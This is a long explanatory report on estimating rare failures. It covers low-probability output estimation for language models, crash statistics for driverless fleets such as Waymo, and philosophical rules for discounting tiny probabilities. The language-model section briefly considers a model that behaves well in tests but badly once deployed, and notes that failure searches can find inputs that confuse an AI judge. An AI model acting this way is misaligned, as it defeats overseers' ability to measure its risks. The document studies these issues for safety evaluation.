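| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
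| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk held up better as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But none of the methods was accurate. A loss of 1.48 would result from overestimating every probability about elevenfold. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, which suggests that the two parts of the activations are not independent.

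Wu and Hilton still think methods that do not search could be useful. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, but the probability of any one output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. They also suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training to lower an estimate based on the model's activations might reduce failures that no search has found.

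### Estimates of zero

Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester who knew the true probabilities would not need the estimates. Their replacement is

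loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q,

which they multiply by p^(α − 2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at any probability. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The exponent α determines which errors cost more. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high costs about as much as one ten times too low. At α = 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from ε. Both losses are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate, so the gain is in handling zeros and in making the asymmetry adjustable.

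Parulekar and Liu also apply splitting to a model's activations. Their method starts with 2,000 activation patterns and scores each by how far the target token is from being the model's choice. At each level, it keeps roughly the best 40%, copies them, and moves the copies by small random steps that stay above the level. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Because activations vary continuously, the method can approach the target gradually, which is harder with text.

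They tested it on the same models and kinds of input, without adjusting any estimates. The average losses were:

| Method | Layers | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1 | 225 | 83,800 |
| | 2 | 443 | 338,000 |
| | 4 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1 | 456 | 312,000 |
| | 2 | 453 | 285,000 |
| | 4 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 1 | 67 | 7.9 |
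| | 2 | 54 | 2,017 |
| | 4 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 1 | 17 | 670 |
| | 2 | 51 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 28 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, splitting did best with one and four layers, and with two layers it did about as well as recombination. At α = 2, recombination did best for every number of layers. Recombination tends to overestimate, which is an advantage when underestimates do more harm, so a tester who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it even where it is less accurate.

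Importance sampling, which won Wu and Hilton's comparison, now came last, mostly because of its estimates of zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 334 for an estimate of zero and about 3 for a tenfold error when the true probability is 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the recombination code, which improved that method's results.

Splitting on activations takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination, and it can reach activation patterns that no text would produce. It also samples from a fitted distribution whose tails the designer has to choose. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a bell curve made 11 of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. With the heavier tails that Parulekar and Liu chose, only one estimate was that far off.

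Even the ground-truth probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5.

### Forecasts from small test sets

Jones and colleagues instead study how much worse the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows, and they use 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000.

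Suppose the worst query in a hundred typically has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues extrapolate by taking the logarithm of the probability twice, which turns this pattern into a straight line.

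The forecast works only if the tail is smooth, meaning that the worst queries in a small test set resemble the worst in a large one. If one query in a million contains a phrase that makes a harmful answer certain, testing 900 ordinary queries won't reveal it.

Better estimates for single queries could improve such forecasts. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Rico Angell and colleagues that alters a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. The method samples whole answers from the altered model, then reweights them to match the original model's probabilities. Testing whole answers is closer to real use than testing a single token.

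### Failures that have no test

Every method here needs a way to decide whether a run failed, and importance sampling also needs the natural probability of each input. No formula gives the probability of a real user's prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the source of inputs, but the result would hold only for the inputs it generates. A prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the test can become common within days if users discover that it defeats the tested system's safeguards and share it.

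Rare-event simulation may miss the worst failures because nobody thought to test for them. Testing for outcomes instead of causes partly solves this problem. A test for collisions covers those caused by ice, brake failure and software faults that no engineer has imagined, provided the simulator can produce these causes. This works less well for language models, where harm often depends on what an answer means.

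For such cases, Wu and Hilton propose using a second model as the judge. For example, to test whether a model writes buggy code, one can give the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and count a final "yes" as a failure. The judge's false-alarm rate must then be lower than the true failure rate. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, the estimated rate will be about a hundred times too high. A search for failures will also tend to find inputs that confuse the judge. People can correct for false alarms by checking a sample of the flagged outputs, but this cannot reveal a kind of failure that the judge never flags.

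Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. They suggest a distribution of inputs wide enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter after release. The tester would then estimate whether the model ever does something catastrophic on that distribution. To avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident, which would exclude lesser harms.

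## Rare situations in data-driven driving

Driving is probably the hardest practical case of learning about rare outcomes. Serious crashes are rare per mile, the situations before them vary widely, and the recorded driving that a car learns from contains almost none of them. Developers then need an enormous number of miles to show that the finished car is safe.

### Learning to drive from recordings

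In *imitation learning*, developers record human drivers and train a network to give a high probability to whatever the driver did in each situation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Human drivers have about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on city streets, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At that rate, 100,000 miles contain 0.4 crashes on average, and about two-thirds of datasets this size contain none. About one in 450 contains a fatal crash.

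More recordings of crashes would not help an imitator much, because it would learn to do what the crashing driver did. Imitation training also doesn't account for consequences, so it penalizes the same steering error equally on an empty road and beside a cyclist.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* therefore added reinforcement learning with simple rewards. In its simplest form, a combined goal of this kind is to maximize

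average return + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions,

where λ determines how closely the policy has to follow the recordings. Suppose 90% of recorded drivers took the shortcut, all of them safely. A pure imitator also takes it 90% of the time. If the program can practise in a simulator that produces the crash at its true rate, the best policy takes the shortcut about 10% of the time with λ = 1 and 72% of the time with λ = 10. If the simulator contains no crashes, the rewards make the policy worse, and with λ = 1 it takes the shortcut 95% of the time.

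The paper grouped its test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. That is a large gain from one change in training, but more than half of the failures may remain.

### Hard scenes, recorded and generated

Developers can also concentrate training on difficult scenes. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to near-accidents, and *DeFIX* (2022) applied it to scenarios where a policy trained by imitation had failed.

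It is safer to select training scenes by what the car's sensors could detect beforehand than by how the scenes ended. If developers keep only the scenes in which a child ran out from behind a parked van, the car learns to expect a child behind every parked van and may never pass one.

When nobody has recorded a dangerous scene, developers can create one with a generative world model, which learns from driving data. They can ask for a scene in which a child runs out near a van on a wet road. This gives them more examples but doesn't tell them how often such scenes occur. Suppose the car hits the child in 20 of 1,000 generated scenes, a failure rate of 2%. That would mean one collision every 5 million miles if such scenes occur once every 100,000 miles, or one every 50 million if they occur once every million. Developers cannot tell which figure is right from the generated scenes, because they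 chose how many to make.

Generated scenes can also be wrong about rare situations, where accuracy matters most. The cyclone experiments showed that a model trained without extreme events may be unable to produce them, or may produce unrealistic ones. If a generated child moves in a way no real child does, the car could learn a useless reaction.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the safety problem in driving comes from the combination of rare safety-critical events and an environment with many variables. Describing ten nearby road users, each with a two-dimensional position, a speed and a direction, takes 40 numbers. Liu and Feng see the same problem in aerospace and in medicine, where a rare disease is hard to detect reliably.

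Its effect on training is easiest to see in a simple policy-gradient method that adds up one update for each step of a drive, with each update scaled by the return of the whole drive. If the action at a step makes no difference to the outcome, that step's update averages to zero over many drives but is usually not zero in any single drive, so it adds only noise.

Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps and only two of them affect whether the car crashes. If the updates from all the steps are independent and have about the same variance, the other 998 steps contribute 99.8% of the variance and none of the useful signal. Most drives contain no dangerous moment, so they add only noise.

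The curse of rarity differs from the more familiar *long tail*, the seemingly endless variety of unusual situations. Suppose dangerous situations occur once per million miles, so that 10 million miles of driving include about ten of them. If they are all of one kind, a developer who fixes the car's response removes the whole danger. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, those ten examples will be of about ten different kinds, and fixing the car's response to all of them removes about 1% of the danger.

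Liu and Feng consider the curse of rarity the root cause of the long-tail problem. Their claim is persuasive for situations that developers can describe and simulate, because they can then produce as many examples as they want, but less so for dangers that nobody has thought to simulate.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Their benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths needs about

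3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below this figure. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Both figures correspond to an average speed of about 25 miles per hour. No known fleet at the time had as many as 100 cars.

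A single death or a lower benchmark raises the requirement considerably. The right benchmark depends on the roads and the counting method. Data from Teoh and colleagues give 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers on city streets. Their figure counts vehicles, so a crash between two cars counts twice, whereas RAND counted deaths on all roads.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed, benchmark 1.09 | Miles needed, benchmark 2.2 |
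|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road, and died after another vehicle hit him and drove off. If there had been only one death in total, Waymo would have driven far enough by the second benchmark but not by the first, and if there had been two, it would fall short of both. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

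Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is modest. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below RAND's benchmark. For 95% confidence, its deaths have to fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the number expected at the benchmark rate. This takes about 5 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 43 deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate of 225 years for the fleet of 100 cars, which matches this calculation, although the article's figure of 500 billion miles appears to be a mistake. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If those reports were three months apart, Waymo would need roughly 24 more years at that pace to reach 5 billion miles.

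Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Kalra added that widespread deployment would be the true test, and that overly strict standards might prevent it.

### Dense reinforcement learning for testing

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce these miles by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. The car under test keeps its ordinary software, and the other vehicles are the learning agents. They start from a model of how people drive and learn when to do something hazardous, such as cutting in.

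Feng and colleagues train these agents only on safety-critical states. Their program removes all other states from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In the drive with 1,000 steps, this would leave two steps, keep the average update the same, and cut its variance by a factor of 500. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), test vehicles then encounter more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

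Importance weights turn the results of these tests into an estimate of the real crash rate, which adaptive stress testing does not provide. The agents can drive normally at ordinary moments, so the weight at those moments is 1. This keeps the weights from multiplying into the enormous products that make importance sampling unreliable over long drives.

The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. The researchers also tested a real automated car on highway and city test tracks, using *augmented reality* to add simulated traffic to the real surroundings.

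The savings apply only to dangers that the traffic model contains, and a model of other vehicles may leave out children or broken traffic lights. The program must also identify which moments are critical. A car that follows another too closely on an otherwise empty road may be in no immediate danger but unable to stop in time ten seconds later. If the program discards the earlier moment, the agents learn nothing about how the danger developed.

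### Crash rates of driverless fleets

By 2026, Waymo had driven far enough for researchers to compare its rates of less serious crashes with those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues studied its first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even tiny contacts involving their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but people often don't report minor crashes. So the three researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept met this standard.

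Waymo's own figures run to June 2026. The company adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table compares both sets of results. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the intervals in the last two rows are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Source and outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
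|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: fatal | 0 | 1.1 | Too few to tell |
| Waymo: any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The reduction in injuries is far too large to be luck, and two different methods give almost the same figure. But the absence of deaths in the IIHS study means very little, because human drivers would also have had a 33% chance of no fatal crash over that distance.

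Estimates for narrower categories are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's estimated rate was 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes, with nine compared with an expected 65.

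Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that the number of crashes in which an airbag opened, which does not depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe". Critics cited by Infobae add that the comparison includes old cars and that much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking.

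### School buses, power cuts and a child in the road

Regulators have investigated situations that barely affect these crash rates. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software by November and announced a recall in December. By late January 2026, the school district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

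Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes investigators' preliminary report on a case in which the car had recognized that something was unusual. On 12 January, it stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Better training on rare scenes would not have prevented the worker's error, though a car that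 recognized the signals itself would not have needed to ask.

None of the Austin violations caused a collision, so the crash table includes none of them. They also don't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief, who referred to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the district, but comparing the two rates would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus.

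Later in January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. But NHTSA is also investigating how the cars should behave near schools at drop-off time. However well a car brakes, it can approach too fast if its planner gives too little weight to the chance that a hidden child will appear.

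A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco because a large power failure had knocked out the traffic lights, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake under the same conditions, so a thousand cars on the road that day provided far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

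### How much a good record says about the worst events

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. Waymo argues that its cars now drive so far that they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. If the cars handled these situations badly, their injury rate could not be so low. This is a good argument about dangers that occur every few thousand or even every few million miles, and it shows that developers can manage a large share of rare situations.

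The evidence from Waymo's crash record does not extend to much rarer disasters. A fleet could cause only one death per billion miles in ordinary crashes, compared with about 11 for human drivers, but also have a software fault that kills 30 people at once, on average once every 2 billion miles. Its total would be 16 deaths per billion miles, worse than the human rate. There is an 87% chance that the fault would not appear in 271 million miles. Nobody has found such a fault in Waymo's cars, but their crash record could not rule one out.

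Waymo also tests its software on reconstructions of past fatal crashes. It says that in simulations of crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results add evidence about deaths that the road miles cannot yet provide. But the reconstructions contain only crashes that human drivers had, and automated cars may fail in other ways. In 2023, a Cruise automated car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. That crash and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 were enough to end both companies' programmes.

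Waymo's record also depends on where its cars drive and on human help. Its published comparison covers city streets but not freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads Waymo has already mapped. Remote workers answer queries from the cars in unusual situations. In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Avoiding situations the cars cannot yet handle is sensible, but it means that the low crash rates do not show how the software would perform in them.

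The figures also combine many software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total. A new version could therefore introduce a rare fault that would not show up until the version had driven much farther. Outsiders know even less about other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either, because only Waymo had published its mileage.

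## Which explicit decision rule a finite-sample planner follows

The planner is best described as maximizing expected utility, as instructed, but with probabilities taken from a small random sample. Because it repeatedly takes the shortcut, it can seem to follow a rule for ignoring small probabilities. Philosophers have worked out several such rules, each of which makes a definite prediction about the shortcut, but none matches the planner's behavior well.

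### Naive and tail discounting

The simplest rule has a threshold t and treats any outcome less likely than t as impossible. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this *naive discounting*. The agent drops the unlikely outcomes, scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1 again, and maximizes expected utility:

value = Σ p(x)u(x) / Σ p(x),

where both sums include only outcomes with p(x) ≥ t. With t = 0.01, only the safe passage remains, and the shortcut is worth 0.999/0.999 = +1.

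Supporters of discounting have proposed much lower thresholds. Besides Buffon's 1 in 10,000, Kosonen lists Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 and Monton's, which is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Condorcet's was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. An agent with any of these thresholds would take the crash into account and wait. A planner with 100 rollouts therefore misses events far more likely than any that these writers would ignore. To have an even chance of sampling an event at Buffon's threshold, it would need about 6,900 rollouts, compared with about 100,000 for Condorcet's and 1.4 quadrillion for Monton's.

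Naive discounting also depends on what counts as a single outcome. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different if the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose the shortcut has ten kinds of crash, each with a probability of 0.1% and a slightly different penalty close to 10,000. An agent with a threshold of 0.5% ignores all ten, although 1% of trips end in a crash.

*Tail discounting* avoids this by adding up the probabilities. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end and scales up the remaining probabilities. With t = 0.5%, it removes only half of the crash probability, values the shortcut at about −49.5, and waits. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) proposes a milder version, in which the agent replaces the extreme values with the value at the cut-off instead of removing them. In the example, the five worst kinds of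 crash would count as the sixth worst, which is still a loss of about 10,000, so the shortcut keeps its true value of about −99. With the single crash of the original example, the shortcut is worth +1 under both versions.

Small chances that an agent ignores one at a time can add up. Rethink Priorities describes an objection in which an asteroid will destroy life on Earth unless it is stopped, and a billion people could each fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, although firing all the missiles would work 63% of the time. Pruss answers by applying the trimming to whole policies instead of single decisions. Taking the shortcut a thousand times leads to a crash 63% of the time, which is far too likely to trim away. A planner can do something similar by making each rollout cover a thousand trips. About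 63 of its 100 rollouts would then contain a crash, but the planner would have to simulate 100,000 trips.

### The planner's choice curve

With up to 10,000 rollouts, the planner takes the shortcut only if it samples no crash. This happens with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability of a crash and N is the number of rollouts. The probability of sampling no crash falls smoothly as p rises and reaches one half near p = 0.69/N, or 0.69% with 100 rollouts. The table compares the planner with an agent that applies naive discounting with a threshold of 0.69%.

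| Crash probability | Expected-value maximizer | Naive discounting, t = 0.69% | Planner with 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Takes it 99.5% of the time |
| 0.1% | Waits | Takes the shortcut | 90.5% |
| 0.3% | Waits | Takes the shortcut | 74.0% |
| 1% | Waits | Waits | 36.6% |
| 2% | Waits | Waits | 13.3% |
| 5% | Waits | Waits | 0.6% |

The threshold is in roughly the right place, but the planner has no sharp cut-off. The crash probability has to rise about 22-fold, from 0.105% to 2.3%, before the planner's chance of taking the shortcut falls from 90% to 10%. More rollouts lower both of these crash probabilities but leave the ratio between them about the same. Tail discounting also fails to reproduce this gradual change, because its agent switches abruptly from one choice to the other.

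The planner sometimes overestimates the probability of a rare crash, which an agent following either rule never does. When a one-in-a-thousand crash appears in a batch of 100 rollouts, the planner gives it at least ten times its true probability. In the first row of the table, the shortcut is worth taking at +0.5, but the planner still refuses it once in 200 decisions.

The halfway point also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a crash were only 20, the planner would prefer to wait only after seeing at least five crashes in 100 rollouts. It would then wait half the time at a crash probability of about 4.7%, close to the true break-even probability of 4.8%. The planner therefore appears to ignore small probabilities only when the penalty is so large that the break-even probability is well below 1/N. With smaller penalties, it behaves more like a somewhat erratic expected-value maximizer.

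### Expected utility on a random sample

A batch of rollouts defines an *empirical distribution*, which gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the batch. If an outcome x appears k times in N rollouts, its empirical probability is k/N. The planner's estimate is

estimated Q = Σ (k/N) u(x),

which is the ordinary formula for expected utility with k/N in place of the true probability. The planner multiplies and adds correctly and takes the best action according to its sample. It neglects the crash because the sample is random and small.

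This description accounts for the whole choice curve, including the occasional overreaction. It also predicts that more computing time can change the planner's choice. With a million rollouts, the planner values the shortcut at about −9 and waits, whereas an agent with a threshold of 1% takes the shortcut however long it calculates. Someone who can observe only an agent's choices could use this difference to tell the two apart.

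The description fits Monte Carlo tree search less well, because early results there influence how many samples each action receives.

Expected-utility maximizers satisfy Independence: if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X to a p chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same. Kosonen shows that tail discounting violates this principle. Suppose an agent can have either nothing or a coin toss that wins 1 or loses 1,000,000. With a threshold of 1%, it chooses nothing. Now suppose the agent gets 1 with probability 98% and faces this choice only in the other 2% of cases. If it has to choose beforehand, it prefers the coin toss, because the chance of the large loss has fallen to 1% and the agent trims it.

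Other people can exploit this reversal. If the agent plans on the coin toss but can change its mind later, it foresees that it will switch to taking nothing when the choice arrives, so it will pay a small fee now to give up the option of switching. Kosonen notes that, whatever happens, it ends up with less money than if it had kept the coin toss throughout.

A planner that uses one empirical distribution for all its choices obeys Independence, but most planners draw new samples for each decision. Suppose a planner runs 50 rollouts of each version of the mixed gamble. It samples no large loss in 60.5% of batches and, if it breaks ties at random, picks the version with the coin toss about half the time. When the choice later arrives, it samples the coin toss again, gets the loss in about 25 of 50 rollouts, and switches to the option of nothing. This preference reversal is similar to a tail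 discounter's, but it happens only some of the time.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the puzzle that led Nicolaus Bernoulli to propose discounting, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The possible prizes contribute equally to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

An expected-value maximizer would pay any price to play. A planner that simulates the game would not, because its sample always has a finite average. In N plays, about N/2 pay $2, N/4 pay $4, and so on, so each prize adds about N dollars to the total. A typical sample includes only about log₂ N different prizes, which gives

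typical sample average ≈ log₂ N.

William Feller proved that the ratio of the sample average over N plays to log₂ N approaches 1 in probability as N grows. The average is about $10 for a thousand plays and $20 for a million, give or take a few dollars. Doubling the computing time adds only about a dollar to the price a planner would typically pay.

Naive discounting with a threshold of 1/N gives nearly the same figure, because it leaves log₂ N prizes that each add about a dollar. Rethink Priorities reports that an agent with a threshold of 10⁻³⁰ values the game at $99. A planner would need about 6 × 10²⁹ simulated plays to reach that value in a typical sample.

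The resemblance fails when a sample includes a huge prize. In about one in 500 batches of a thousand plays, at least one game pays more than a million dollars, and the estimate exceeds $1,000. Rare batches with even larger estimates make the mean over all possible batches infinite. The typical estimate for this game is therefore almost useless for predicting the mean estimate, which is an extreme form of what happens with the shortcut.

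### Separate samples and shared scenarios

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998), an economics paper, describes a very similar rule, in which a player tries each action once and then adopts the one that turned out best. Its example is a newcomer to a town who tries every route to work and keeps to the quickest. The newcomer may reject the best route because a baseball game blocked it that day. A player following this rule would try the shortcut once, with a 99.9% chance of finding it safe and adopting it.

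Osborne and Rubinstein also consider players who try each action k times. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) studies a population in which agents occasionally try every action k times, against a new opponent each time, and adopt the action with the highest average payoff. A planner that runs k rollouts of each action and picks the one with the highest average follows the same rule, but its environment doesn't change when other agents learn.

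Sampling each action separately can make an agent choose an action that is worse in every possible situation. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, two people each own two books and decide how many to give the other. Each person values each of their own books at 1 and each of the other person's at 3. Keeping both books is better whatever the other person does. Yet the game has an equilibrium in which about 28% of players give away one book and 20% give away both, because they happened to meet a generous partner when they tried giving and a less generous one when they tried keeping. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, in equilibrium, an action that is always worse than another is never the more common of the two.

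These players violate a principle Kosonen calls *statewise dominance*, under which an agent should prefer an option that turns out at least as well as another in every state and better in some possible state. Suppose a driver can take either of two shortcuts across the same stretch of ice, but one charges a toll of 0.5. The free shortcut is better by 0.5 whether or not the car crashes. A planner that runs 100 separate rollouts of each shortcut will still choose the toll road 8.7% of the time, mostly because its rollouts included a crash on the free road and none on the toll road.

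Planners such as DESPOT prevent this by testing every action on the same scenarios. The difference between the two averages is then

(1/N) Σ [u(free, scenario i) − u(toll, scenario i)].

Every term is 0.5, so the free shortcut is ahead by exactly 0.5 in every batch. More generally, if no term is negative, the average difference cannot be negative.

A planner that tests every option on the same sampled scenarios can still rate a better option as equal to a worse one. Rethink Priorities gives the example of two missiles with the same tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, where one also brings its owner a billion dollars if it hits. An agent that rounds the chance down to zero is indifferent between them, and so is a planner whose sampled scenarios contain no hit.

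Shared scenarios also don't help when the dangers are unrelated. If one road has a 0.1% chance of a crash and another has an independent 0.2% chance, 7.8% of 100-scenario samples will contain crashes only on the safer road.

### Rules behind the other mechanisms

Other mechanisms that make agents neglect or exaggerate rare outcomes correspond to different rules. Some of these mechanisms apply a fixed limit, so they resemble the philosophers' rules more closely than sampling does.

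| Mechanism | Closest explicit rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging a finite sample | Maximize expected utility on a random empirical distribution | The probabilities change with every batch |
| Cutting branches below a fixed probability | Naive discounting | The limit applies to each path separately |
| Top-p decoding | Drop the least likely outcomes and renormalize | It drops tokens, which may not match outcomes |
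| Planning for the likeliest outcome | Treat the most likely outcome as certain | Even a 40% chance can count as zero |
| Reward clipping | Maximize a bounded utility function | Designers usually choose the bounds for stable training |
| Narrow Huber loss | Maximize roughly the median return | Designers choose it to limit large updates |
| Uncorrected oversampling | Give rare outcomes too much weight | The training program determines how much |

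Branch cut-offs share naive discounting's difficulty with deciding what counts as one outcome. With a cut-off of 0.5%, a crash with a probability of 1% stays in the tree. If the model instead splits that crash into four equally likely kinds, each has a probability of 0.25% and the planner drops them all. A more detailed model can therefore make the planner less cautious. To match naive discounting, the planner must also scale up the remaining probabilities, which some planners do not do.

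Top-p sampling limits the total probability it removes, so it always leaves something to evaluate. Pruss points out that such a rule is incomplete unless it specifies which unlikely outcomes to drop first. His lottery pays a whole number of dollars from −1 upwards, with every prize equally likely. If the largest prize is $1,000, dropping the top 5% of prizes gives an average of $474.50, whereas dropping the bottom 5% gives $524.50. Top-p drops the least likely outcomes first but has to break ties arbitrarily.

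Renormalizing can also make an improvement look like a loss. Kosonen compares two gambles. The first pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The second is the same except that in one state, with a probability of 0.01, it pays $100 instead of $10. It is obviously better. Suppose a language model predicts both gambles perfectly, with one token for each prize, and the agent samples its predictions with top-p at 0.95. The agent never sees the $100 prize in either case, and its estimates approach

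first gamble: (0.50 × 10)/0.99 ≈ 5.05

second gamble: (0.49 × 10)/0.98 = 5.00.

It therefore prefers the worse gamble, and more sampling makes this preference more certain. Naive discounting with a threshold of 3% gives the same two values. Tail discounting with the same threshold gives both gambles a value of about 5.1. Kosonen's version then breaks the tie by comparing the undiscounted expected values, which favour the second gamble.

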